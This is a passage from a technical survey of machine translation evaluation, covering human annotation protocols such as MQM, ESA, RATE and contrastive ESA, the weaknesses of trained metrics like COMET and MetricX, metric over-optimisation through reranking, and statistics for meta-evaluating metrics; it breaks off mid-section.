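Raters rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the errors a colleague had marked, and about a tenth of those they had marked themselves. They accepted the rest in some form and marked new errors, more than half as many as had been marked originally. Even when they reviewed their own work, they added far more error marks than they deleted. Missed errors therefore seem to cause more of the disagreement than differences of opinion do, although some raters may have accepted errors just because they were already marked on the screen.

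### One rater for every version

The cheapest remedy for inconsistent ratings is to change only how translations are assigned to raters. One rater may call an error major that another calls minor, but such differences largely cancel out if the same rater judges every system's translation of a text, as in Google's 2021 study.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this on nearly 140,000 MQM segment ratings of translations from English into German and Chinese. Three raters had judged each document, seeing one translation at a time. By sampling from these ratings, the researchers simulated many smaller studies and calculated how often one study's findings would hold in another:

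stable ranking probability = (ordered pairs of studies in which the second confirms the direction of every significant difference in the first) / (all ordered pairs of studies)

For English to German, giving all versions of a text to one rater roughly doubled this probability compared with unrestricted assignment, at no extra cost. With a fixed budget, rating many documents once was also better than rating half as many twice. Single ratings are a good choice for ranking translation systems, but any error the one rater overlooks stays unmarked.

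### Dropping the categories

Error Span Annotation (ESA) reduces the annotator's work. The annotator sees the source and its translation in the context of the whole document, highlights each error and labels it minor or major, but doesn't assign it a category. The annotator marks omitted content with a "missing" tag, then scores the segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect). These scores determine the ranking of systems.

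Kocmi and colleagues tried ESA on English-to-German translations. Annotating a segment typically took 34 seconds, compared with 49 for MQM, and did not require trained MQM experts, who can cost twice as much. ESA and a fresh round of MQM each put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's MQM ratings. ESA scores from different groups of annotators also agreed more closely than MQM scores did (correlations of 0.48 and 0.28), but the two MQM rounds in that comparison had used different software.

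The trial included translations in which the researchers had replaced a few words with random ones. ESA annotators scored the damaged version below the original in 86% of cases but highlighted the damage in only 56%. For MQM the figures were 78% and 76%. An ESA annotator can lower the score without marking anything, which doesn't harm a ranking but leaves a less complete record of the errors. Because ESA has no error categories, the record also doesn't distinguish a major error that changes the meaning from one that makes the text hard to read.

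WMT adopted ESA in 2024, and for the 2025 campaign Kocmi and colleagues used it for all but two language pairs.

### Slower work by better-qualified raters

Half a minute is not long to check a paragraph for subtle errors. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, went in the opposite direction with a method called RATE. The annotator sees a source segment in context with eight translations of it, and for each translation does the following:

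1. Highlight every error and choose one of ten categories, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, or "other".
2. Give it a severity from 1 (negligible or debatable) to 5 (critical), where 3 is for errors between minor and major.
3. Score the whole segment separately for accuracy and for fluency, each out of 100.

Thirteen professional translators applied RATE to part of WMT's 2024 English-to-Russian data. A second group, who had good English but were not required to have translation training, applied ESA to the same texts.

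| | WMT's ESA | Popov and colleagues' ESA | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Distinct quality groups among eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

(The 34 seconds is probably the figure from the English-to-German trial. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) gives about 68 seconds for English-to-Russian ESA in 2025, against 14 minutes for its own RATE experts.)

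The second group used nearly the same method as WMT's annotators but found five times as many errors, so most of the increase did not require RATE's categories or severities. Popov and colleagues credit the choice of annotators, but this group also had extra examples in its guidelines and saw eight translations together, either of which could have helped. The RATE experts marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, while WMT's annotators marked only 21% of those the RATE experts marked. This would be expected if WMT's annotators, who worked faster, mostly saw the obvious errors, although annotators who highlight more text also overlap with others more often by chance.

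RATE again scored accuracy and fluency separately, where ESA had combined them into a single score. A system called Dubformer scored higher than the human translation on accuracy (83.7 to 80.8) and lower on fluency (84.1 to 87.1), but their averages were almost identical.

RATE is too expensive for most campaigns. It took about eleven times as long as the published time for ESA, and its experts earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA group.

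### A second pass

Re-annotation also takes more time, but the extra time goes to checking existing work. To measure the benefit, Riley and colleagues compared a rater who reviewed their own annotations with one of two raters who reviewed each other's. After the second pass, character-level F1 between the two rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German. Neither rater had influenced the other's work, so they had probably converged on real errors.

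The gain is modest for a second round of expert work, and agreement remained low. But the gain shows that an ordinary expert annotation is incomplete even by the annotator's own standards.

### Several translations at once

A rater who judges every version of a text may still treat the same error differently each time. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at errors that appeared in both of two translations of the same source. When annotators saw the translations separately, they marked the shared errors consistently only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw them side by side, consistency rose to 68% and 79%.

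Comparing translations side by side can also expose errors. Outputs A and B differ on whether the authority rejected the application, so an annotator who sees both has to check the German to find out which is right. In a sample of Chinese-to-English segments, Song and colleagues found many accuracy errors that annotators had missed when working on translations separately but marked when they saw them side by side. However, the same people had done the separate annotation a year earlier, so experience could explain some of the improvement. Comparison also can't expose an error that every translation shares.

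*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several translations. The annotator sees them in columns beside the source, highlights minor and major errors in each, and scores each from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, with a written description for each range of scores. The guidelines require annotators to mark any unsupported extra text as a major error. Even with one translation on the screen, the new guidelines and interface reduced the average gap between two annotators' scores from 15.9 points to 13.4, though each segment took longer.

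In the main test, professional translators rated ten English-to-Japanese translations, with one to four of them on the screen.

| Translations shown | Seconds per segment | Average gap between annotators | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at once, which cut annotation time by 31% and gave the closest scores. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a system's score by only about half a point on average, and shuffling spreads this effect across systems. But annotators marked fewer errors with three translations than with one, so part of the time saved came from highlighting less.

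WMT announced contrastive human evaluation as one of its largest changes for 2026.

### Suggestions from a program

Annotators spend much of their time searching for errors, and a program could do the first search. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GEMBA, a tool that prompts GPT-4 to list errors, highlight some in translations before giving them to ESA annotators. The annotators corrected the highlighting and then chose the score themselves.

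With GEMBA's help, annotators ended up with 1.63 errors per segment, compared with 0.45 without it. GEMBA alone had supplied 1.51. The time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52. The time per error fell from 71 seconds to 31, mainly because more errors were marked. Skipping segments in which GEMBA found no errors would save more, almost a quarter of the budget, and would change the order of only one pair of systems. However, annotators had added at least one error to 12% of those segments.

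One risk is that annotators accept whatever the program highlights. Zouhar and colleagues found no sign that annotators edited the highlights less as they went on. The researchers also inserted random words into translations, which GEMBA's highlighting left unmarked. Assisted annotators marked this damage in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for unassisted annotators. However, assisted annotators were less likely to give the damaged version a lower score (76% against 86%).

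Those checks cover errors that the program misses. Riley and colleagues tested the opposite case, where the program marks errors that aren't there, by falsely marking random short stretches of text as major errors in one document for each language pair. Raters left 13% of these false errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. The medians were lower, 9% and 14%, because a few raters left many unchanged, including one who left 79%. An evaluator who uses suggestions would do well to plant some false ones and check each rater separately.

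Real suggestions brought the raters' work closer to the human re-annotations, but saved only 12% of their time in one language pair and 2% in the other. Without suggestions, these raters had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the programs, while the ESA annotators had marked less than a third as many as GEMBA. Suggestions probably help most when annotators work quickly. Both experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and current ones may be more useful.

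Agreement between annotators is a poor test of this method, because people who start from the same highlighting will agree more even when it is wrong. Zouhar and colleagues warn against using assisted annotations to test metrics, because the results would favour the program that made the suggestions.

### Real errors that count as false alarms

Researchers test automatic error detectors against human annotations, so gaps in those annotations affect the results. The error detection task at WMT (2026) takes its correct answers from contrastive ESA. Its scoring program pairs each predicted error with at most one human-annotated error and gives credit for the characters they share. An unmatched prediction lowers precision, and a major one counts four times as much as a minor one.

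Suppose a passage contains five equally serious errors and the annotator marked only one. A detector that finds four, including the marked one, has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.4. A detector that finds only the marked error has an F1 of 1.0. Against a complete list of the errors, the first detector's F1 would be 0.89 and the second's would be 0.33.

The Russian data suggests that this is a practical problem. If the errors marked by the RATE experts had been scored as predictions against WMT's 2024 annotations, their precision would have been about 21% and their recall 90%, for an F1 of roughly 0.34. Most of the errors they marked would have counted as false alarms, even though they had worked eleven times as long.

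Incomplete labels do not fully explain the low scores of automatic detectors. Almaghout and colleagues cite results from WMT in 2025, where the best detectors had a character-level F1 of 9% to 13% and human annotators had 47%. The humans were scored against the same incomplete labels, so much of that gap must have other causes. But the human score also means that even a perfect detector should not be expected to come near 100%.

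Labels for error-free text have the same weakness, because an annotator may have left a segment unmarked only because they read it quickly. In a companion task on finding error-free segments, WMT (2026) also requires the human score to reach a threshold. This should exclude some segments where an annotator lowered the score for a problem but did not highlight the problem.

Having people review a detector's unmatched predictions would be fairer. When raters in the re-annotation experiment reviewed errors that the programs had marked, they kept 71% and 75% of them, either unchanged or altered. They kept only 18% and 29% of the planted false errors, so deference cannot explain most of that acceptance. Riley and colleagues propose using human re-annotation to build test sets for metrics, especially metrics that mark individual errors.

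## Metrics trained on human judgments and the errors they miss, 2019 to 2026

Around 2019, researchers began training neural networks to predict the score a person would give a translation, using human judgments that WMT had already collected. These metrics agree with human raters much more often than BLEU does. But a network can learn only from what the raters marked, and even experts leave many errors unmarked.

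### How COMET works

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, described one of the most widely used of these metrics. It scores a translation in four steps:

1. A multilingual network called XLM-RoBERTa reads the source, the output and the reference separately. It turns every token into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The network's earlier training, which consisted of filling in hidden words in many languages, tends to give words with similar meanings similar vectors.
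2. COMET averages the token vectors of each text. This leaves one vector for the source (s), one for the output (h, for "hypothesis") and one for the reference (r).
3. It compares h with s and with r, position by position, by multiplying the numbers (⊙) and by taking the size of the difference between them. It joins the results to h and r in one long list, x.
4. A smaller network turns x into a score.

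x = [ h ; r ; h ⊙ s ; h ⊙ r ; |h − s| ; |h − r| ]

For example, if h begins with 0.8 and 0.1 and r begins with 0.7 and −0.5, then |h − r| begins with 0.1 and 0.6, so the two texts are close at the first position and far apart at the second. Training adjusts both networks to make the average of (predicted score − human score)² as small as possible over thousands of rated translations. In the process, the smaller network learns which gaps go with low ratings, without anyone deciding in advance what a gap at a given position means.

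The source appears in x only in combination with the output. Rei and colleagues tried adding s by itself, but this helped in only eight of 18 language pairs, and the gains were negligible. They left it out because they thought the most important information came from the reference.

COMET's developers trained one version on MQM scores for just 12,000 translated customer-service messages. They tested it on pairs of English-to-German translations from WMT 2019 whose human scores differed by more than 25 points out of 100. BLEU scored the better translation higher in 62% of pairs, and this version of COMET did so in 70%. COMET improved on BLEU but still failed on 30% of the pairs, even though human raters had found them easy to tell apart.

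Other trained metrics differ mainly in their inputs. BLEURT processes the output together with the reference and does not use the source. CometKiwi processes the output together with the source and needs no reference, so it is a quality estimation metric. Processing two texts together lets the network compare individual words, whereas COMET compares only whole-sentence averages, which may weaken the effect of a single missing "not".

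Google's MetricX builds on larger language models. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) took the company's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and trained it first on Direct Assessment scores, then on a mixture of those and MQM scores. The input names the source and target languages, and the same model works with or without a reference translation. The training data also includes artificial bad translations of kinds rare in WMT's data, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

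At WMT in 2024, MetricX and XCOMET (a version of COMET that also marks error spans) were among the metrics that agreed best with expert ratings. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports average agreement scores of 0.72 for both, compared with 0.69 for COMET and BLEURT, 0.64 for CometKiwi and 0.59 for BLEU.

### Wrong years and wrong names

An average over a test set reveals little about errors that occur in only a few sentences. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) therefore looked for bad translations that COMET scores highly.

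A translation system normally searches for the output that it considers most probable. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, it generates many candidates and keeps the one that is most similar to the others on average, with a metric as the measure of similarity. Amrhein and Sennrich generated a set C of 100 random candidates for each source x. COMET scored every candidate h against every other candidate h′, which took the place of the reference:

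chosen output = the h in C with the highest value of (1/100) × Σ COMET(x, h, h′), summed over all h′ in C

If COMET barely penalises a type of error, a candidate translation containing it can score highest. One German sentence said that a musician named Green had left a band in 1970. Most candidates for sentences like this had the right number, but the highest-scoring candidate for this one was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980."

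Amrhein and Sennrich then checked the numbers in about 2,000 chosen translations between English and German. (The metric chrF++ in the table counts matching runs of characters and words.)

| Metric used to choose the output | Numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on Direct Assessment | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on MQM scores | 16.6% |

The version trained on expert annotation did worst, so better human judgments did not cure the problem.

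To measure the weakness directly, they changed one thing at a time in a correct translation and recorded how far its average COMET score fell. In German-to-English translation, replacing a noun with a different noun lowered the score by 0.320, replacing a person's name by 0.122, and replacing a number by only 0.064. Two good human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so a change of wording could affect the score more than a wrong number.

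A test at WMT in 2021 seems to contradict this, because COMET mostly scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. But the numbers were the only difference between the two, so even a tiny penalty ranked them correctly. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, and smoother phrasing easily outweighs a small penalty for the wrong year.

Retraining helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers and names to COMET's training data, giving them reduced scores. With the largest score reduction, the retrained metric penalised several of these errors more than equivalent changes to nouns, but it still penalised single-digit changes too little. The researchers suspected that XLM-RoBERTa gives different numbers very similar vectors, which later training can't easily undo. They also noticed, but did not count, some winning translations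 that reversed the meaning, as output A does ("The authority rejected the application").

### Pairs of good and bad translations

Amrhein and Sennrich tested one metric on one language pair. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) built *ACES*, a challenge set for testing many metrics on chosen kinds of error. It covers 68 kinds, mostly from MQM's accuracy category, with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and a worse one containing the error. A metric passes if it scores the good translation strictly higher.

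A second paper by Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), also titled *ACES*, gives results for metrics at WMT in 2023 as a correlation:

τ = (passes − failures) / (passes + failures)

The share of passes is therefore (1 + τ)/2, and a coin toss would score 50%. The table converts their results to percentages.

| Error in the worse translation | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | MetricX-23 | XCOMET |
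|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted phrase | 71 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 78 | 89 |
| Added phrase | 87 | 72 | 65 | 77 | 49 | 66 |
| Wrong number, name, date or unit, or a nonsense word | 29 | 57 | 56 | 73 | 83 | 78 |
| More specific than the source | 8 | 60 | 75 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| Less specific than the source | 7 | 51 | 63 | 80 | 79 | 81 |
| Conflict with real-world knowledge | 12 | 69 | 69 | 79 | 88 | 85 |
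| Good translation into a similar but wrong language | 83 | 77 | 54 | 35 | 26 | 29 |

(ACES calls the errors in the third row hallucinations, though most of them would be ordinary mistranslations by the stricter definition used in translation research.)

The newer metrics handled numbers and names much better than COMET had. MetricX-23 got 83% of those pairs right, compared with 56% for COMET-22, and it was also much better at judging whether a translation was too general or too specific. Several metrics from 2023 had become better at recognising when a system had copied a source sentence without translating it.

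Trained metrics still had trouble detecting additions. BLEU, which penalises any word that is not in the reference, beat every trained metric in the table, and MetricX-23 did no better than chance. One reason may be that the training data contained few penalised additions. In the expert ratings of WMT's 2020 systems, additions accounted for about 1% of the machine translations' penalty points for German and less than that for English.

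The newer metrics were also worse at rejecting output in the wrong language. MetricX-23 and XCOMET scored it higher than a translation in the right language in more than 70% of the pairs. Multilingual networks learn to give similar vectors to sentences with matching meanings, which makes it harder to detect the wrong language. MetricX-25's input names the languages, partly to help it recognise when untranslated text is appropriate, and this could also help it reject output in the wrong language.

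### Too much weight on the reference

COMET's designers had expected the reference to matter most, but ACES shows that relying on it can cause errors when it is ambiguous. In some examples, the English reference contains "since", which can mean "because" or "from the time that", and only the source shows which is right. MetricX-23 favored the second meaning every time, so it got all 106 examples with that meaning right and all 106 with the first meaning wrong. Across all the examples that could be resolved only from the source, including ones about the gender of a nurse or doctor, MetricX-23 scored 50% and COMET-22 scored 53%, while CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, scored 78%.

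XCOMET also scored 78%, even when given a reference. Amrhein and colleagues suspected that training one model to work both with and without references had taught it to use the source. MetricX has been trained in a similar way since 2024, so it may have improved as well.

Wording that resembles the reference can also hide an error. In one example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." The worse translation changes only "Madonna" to "Garza." The good translation has the right names but lists them in a different order and says "the record" instead of "the album." Reference-based metrics became much less accurate as the good translation's wording moved further from the reference, while reference-free metrics lost less accuracy. On another set, where the worse translation shared most of the reference's words but changed the meaning, reference-based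 metrics averaged about 53% accuracy and reference-free metrics about 64%.

*ACES* recommends combining metrics of different designs, because none did well on everything. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion from results for 50 metrics. It also recommends that metrics label errors instead of only giving scores.

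Each example in ACES is built around a single source sentence. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) introduced a framework for generating contrastive test sets of whole documents. Developers can run sentence-level metrics on longer passages, but it is unclear whether the scores reflect a document's quality, including its coherence and consistency.

### How large the penalty is

CometKiwi's 96% for omissions means that it usually ranks an incomplete translation below a fuller one. Like the 2021 test with swapped numbers, this result doesn't measure how much lower the score is. Someone who has only one translation and must decide whether to trust it needs the penalty to be large.

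*AskQE* (2025) gives the average scores from reference-free versions of XCOMET and MetricX after different changes to a translation. These are the results from English to Spanish:

| Change | Severity of the change | XCOMET (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Minor | 0.926 | 1.83 |
| Synonym | Minor | 0.882 | 3.33 |
| Addition that affects the meaning | Critical | 0.885 | 2.52 |
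| Omission | Critical | 0.870 | 3.46 |
| Altered meaning | Critical | 0.712 | 6.51 |

Both metrics clearly penalised altered meanings. But a critical omission lowered the score hardly more than a synonym did, and a critical addition lowered it less than a synonym. No threshold could reject most of the omissions without also rejecting many harmless synonyms. The pattern was almost the same for French. For Hindi, however, critical omissions and additions scored clearly worse than synonyms, so the problem depends on the language.

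Two contributions to WMT in 2026 pursue the question, according to Machine Translate's programme. Silchenko's "QEbreak" audits how differently quality metrics treat omissions and additions. Silchenko pre-registered the audit, fixing its hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. Thavarasa and colleagues examine omissions that reference-free metrics are poorly equipped to detect. Some languages require speakers to express distinctions that the source language leaves unspecified. If a translation leaves one out, nothing in the source reveals the gap, and the paper's title calls such an omission "free".

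*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, manually compared automatic scores with human annotations. The two agreed in most cases, but the metrics tended to favour literal translations and did not always account for which words in a sentence mattered most. In one case, the automatic scores were much higher than the human score even though crucial information was missing or wrong.

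*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) first found that all the metrics it tested could distinguish a real translation from an unrelated or scrambled one. They were much less sensitive to a wrong tense, a wrong title or an ancient word translated in its modern sense, so the newest metrics can't be relied on to detect a plausible error in one word. No metric was reliable for every kind of error, though almost none penalized acceptable variations, such as a different way of writing a name.

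### When the metric becomes the target

Amrhein and Sennrich used minimum Bayes risk decoding to expose COMET's faults, but many developers use it to produce translations. Reranking by quality estimation is an alternative that takes less computation. The system generates several candidates, a metric such as CometKiwi scores each one against the source, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. Developers can also use the metric in training, by rewarding the system for outputs that score well.

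These methods can produce better translations. In German-to-English tests, reranking with an early reference-free version of COMET replaced many hallucinated outputs with correct ones. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a study in which people preferred outputs chosen with BLEURT to outputs from the usual search, as long as the translation system was good enough.

But the score rises more than the quality does. Suppose that a metric's score for a candidate is the candidate's true quality plus a random error, and that both follow normal distributions and are independent. Choosing the highest score then favours candidates with high quality and candidates with lucky errors. If σ_q is the standard deviation of quality and σ_e is that of the error, the expected gains are related as follows:

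gain in quality = gain in score × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

If the candidates' quality and the metric's error both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-scoring of 100 candidates will be about 18 points above average on the metric but only about 9 points better in quality. An evaluator who uses the same metric will report the full 18. The gap can be larger with real metrics, because their errors are not random. If a metric misses wrong numbers in fluent sentences, a system that consistently makes that mistake can benefit every time.

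WMT's organisers warned about this when they published automatic scores in 2025, before the human results were ready. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, cautioned that the ranking might favour systems that used reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. Their scores came from trained metrics and from two LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to rate translations. The two kinds of evaluator sometimes disagreed sharply:

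| System and target language (from English) | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT, Egyptian Arabic | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Egyptian Arabic | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| Laniqo, Czech | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1, Czech | 0.630 | 0.576 | −6.6 | 89.7 | 84.2 |

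All three trained metrics ranked Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini in Arabic, but both language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, ranked it below. For Czech, the trained metrics slightly favoured Laniqo over GPT-4.1, while the judges scored Laniqo 17 to 20 points lower. GPT-4.1 may have scored its own translations too highly, but Command A, a model from a different company, also scored them above Laniqo's.

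Such disagreement doesn't prove that a system has exploited a metric, since the judges could be wrong. There is stronger evidence of exploitation in the low human score for Icelandic given to Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers trained it with automatic metrics.

### Remedies

Optimising with one metric and evaluating with another is a safeguard only if the two metrics make different errors, and most trained metrics learn from the same WMT ratings. In 2025 Pombal and colleagues gave the name "metric interference" to the problem of developing and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones. Kocmi and colleagues also noted that the scores of trained metrics are often highly correlated.

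Another remedy is to choose translations with several metrics at once, so that a candidate can't win just because one metric misses its errors. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) proposes such ensembles and acknowledges that they need more computing power. With 100 candidates, minimum Bayes risk decoding already requires 10,000 scores for each source sentence, and every further metric adds another 10,000. An ensemble also offers little protection against a weakness that all its metrics share, such as a low penalty for added content.

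WMT's 2025 ranking averaged reference-based metrics, a reference-free metric and the LLM judges, in the hope that their faults would differ. The average still put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in Arabic and Gemini eighth. Some teams had also already used the organisers' judging method as a training reward. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that trained metrics were reliable, the organisers went back to chrF++, which counts matching characters and words. They treated all the automatic rankings as provisional and replaced them with human results wherever people had evaluated the systems.

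## How metrics themselves are tested, 2020 to 2026

To decide which metrics to trust, researchers score the same translations with a metric and with human raters, then calculate how well the two sets of scores agree. They call this meta-evaluation. System-level tests compare average scores for whole translation systems, and segment-level tests compare scores for single segments.

Choosing the statistic has been difficult because nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so researchers can't check a statistic's results against it. They have instead looked for cases where a statistic gives a plainly wrong result, and then tried to fix the statistic.

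### One very bad system

WMT at first used Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the systems. It penalises a metric for swapping two neighbouring systems even if their quality is almost the same. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, recount how the organisers moved in 2014 to Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves. With mᵢ for the metric's score for system i, hᵢ for the human score, and m̄ and h̄ for the averages:

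r = Σ (mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[ Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ (hᵢ − h̄)² ]

The correlation between human and metric scores is 1 if they rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. If people give four systems 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric gives them 52, 50, 53 and 51, the correlation is 0. Adding a much worse fifth system, which people give 40 and the metric gives 30, raises the correlation to 0.99, although the metric is no better at telling the four good systems apart.

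Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same effect in WMT's 2019 results. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were much worse than the others, and removing them changed the correlations as follows:

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 compares the output with the source and needs no reference. Its scores for the other 20 systems were unrelated to human judgments, although it had looked almost as good as BLEU.

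Mathur and colleagues proposed a rule for removing outliers. It uses medians, because a very bad system distorts the mean and the standard deviation that would otherwise expose it:

MAD = 1.483 × median of |hᵢ − median(h)|

zᵢ = (hᵢ − median(h)) / MAD, and system i is an outlier if zᵢ is above 2.5 or below −2.5

In the invented example, the median is 71 and the MAD is 1.483, so the fifth system has a z of −20.9. The rule looks only at human scores, because a sharp disagreement between the metric and the human judges may be the best evidence of a fault in the metric and should not be discarded. The rule can still hide such a fault. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English-to-Russian system, and its correlation with human scores was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. The researchers therefore advised against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

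They also questioned a worrying result from 2019, that metrics seemed to fail on the strongest systems. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was −1 for the top four systems but 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth. Correlations from four systems of similar quality are mostly noise, whether the systems are good or bad.

### Choosing between two systems

Developers mostly use a metric to decide whether a new system is better than an old one. Mathur and colleagues checked five metrics on 1,362 pairs of systems from 2019. An improvement of one or two BLEU points, which is typical of published papers, matched a real improvement in human judgments only about half the time. More than half of each metric's wrong decisions were shared by all the others, so a second metric that agrees with the first is weaker confirmation than it seems.

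Kocmi and colleagues made this decision the basis of a statistic in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021):

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in which the metric and the humans prefer the same system) / (all pairs)

In the invented example, the metric orders three of the six pairs of good systems correctly, an accuracy of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Adding the fifth system raises the accuracy only to 0.7, or 7 of 10 pairs. An outlier can still inflate a metric's score, but much less than before. WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021. This measure carries the same information as a much older statistic, Kendall's τ, which equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.

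Because the human ranking also contains errors, a metric cannot realistically achieve a perfect score. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends that organisers publish an estimated upper limit beside the results to show how much metrics could still improve.

### Ties between translations

Human scores for two translations of the same segment are often equal, although system averages almost never are. An expert who finds no errors in either translation gives both a penalty of 0. COMET might give them 0.90 and 0.88, and a test that only checks whether a metric picks the better translation has no sensible way to score this result. Leaving out tied pairs would ignore a metric's ability to identify equally good translations, which is useful.

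In 2023, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed giving credit for ties:

acc_eq = (pairs in the right order + pairs that both the metric and the humans tie) / (all pairs)

Many metrics hardly ever produce exact ties, so tie calibration treats any difference in a metric's scores up to a threshold ε as a tie. It chooses the ε at which the metric agrees with human judgments on the most pairs of translations. Suppose the human penalties for three translations are 0, 0 and 5, and the metric's scores are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.60. Without calibration, the metric gets two of the three pairs right, missing the tie between the first two translations. With ε at 0.05, it gets all three right.

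Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, found that WMT's tests favoured metrics with continuous scores. Tie calibration is a likely reason. A metric that can give any decimal has many possible tie thresholds, so it can produce almost exactly the number of ties that suits the data, while one that adds up whole penalty points has only a few possible thresholds.

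### How confident the humans were

Pairwise accuracy also treats every pair of systems as equally clear. When two systems are practically tied in the human ratings, a metric still gains or loses a full point, even though the result is close to chance. Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the human ratings and the metric's scores each rank one system above the other.

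The confidence comes from a permutation test. For each segment, a program randomly swaps or keeps the scores of systems A and B, then recalculates the difference between their averages. It does this 1,000 times. The value p is the share of these shuffles in which A's lead is at least as large as in the real data. A p near 0 means strong evidence that A is better, a p near 1 means strong evidence for B, and 0.5 means the scores don't separate them. Over all pairs of systems,

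soft pairwise accuracy = the mean of 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

| Situation | p_human | p_metric | Pairwise credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are sure that A is better | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Humans are sure of A, metric barely prefers A | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Humans are sure of A, metric barely prefers B | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Humans barely prefer A, metric is sure of A | 0.48 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.53 |
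| Humans are sure of A, metric is sure of B | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

The second and third rows describe almost the same behaviour and get almost the same credit under soft accuracy. In the fourth, the metric loses credit because its result is much more certain than the human judgments it should match.

Pairwise accuracy, the old statistic, was also too coarse to rank metrics well. WMT's 2022 English-to-German test had 14 systems, which make 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy could take only 92 values, and most metrics fell in a narrow part of that range. The 21 metrics received only 11 different scores, and five metrics tied on the same score. Soft accuracy gave each of the 21 metrics a different score. Across six test sets, it yielded 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics than pairwise accuracy did, and it was more stable when Thompson and colleagues left out some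 translation systems. WMT made soft accuracy its official system-level statistic in 2024.

A metric that could never separate any two systems would have a p-value of 0.5 for every pair and would earn at least half credit each time, so a score of 0.6 is poor. A low p-value shows only that a difference is unlikely to be chance on this test set, not that the difference is large or would recur on another kind of text.

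### Metrics with missing information

Perrella and colleagues looked for faults in WMT's tests by building metrics that could not judge a translation properly, which they called sentinels, and checking whether the tests ranked them near the bottom. They trained the sentinels on human ratings, as developers do with ordinary metrics, but gave each one only part of the usual input: one received only the source, one only the reference and one only the output.

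WMT included all three in 2024. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports their English-to-German results under several segment-level statistics. The figures in brackets are ranks among 26 metrics.

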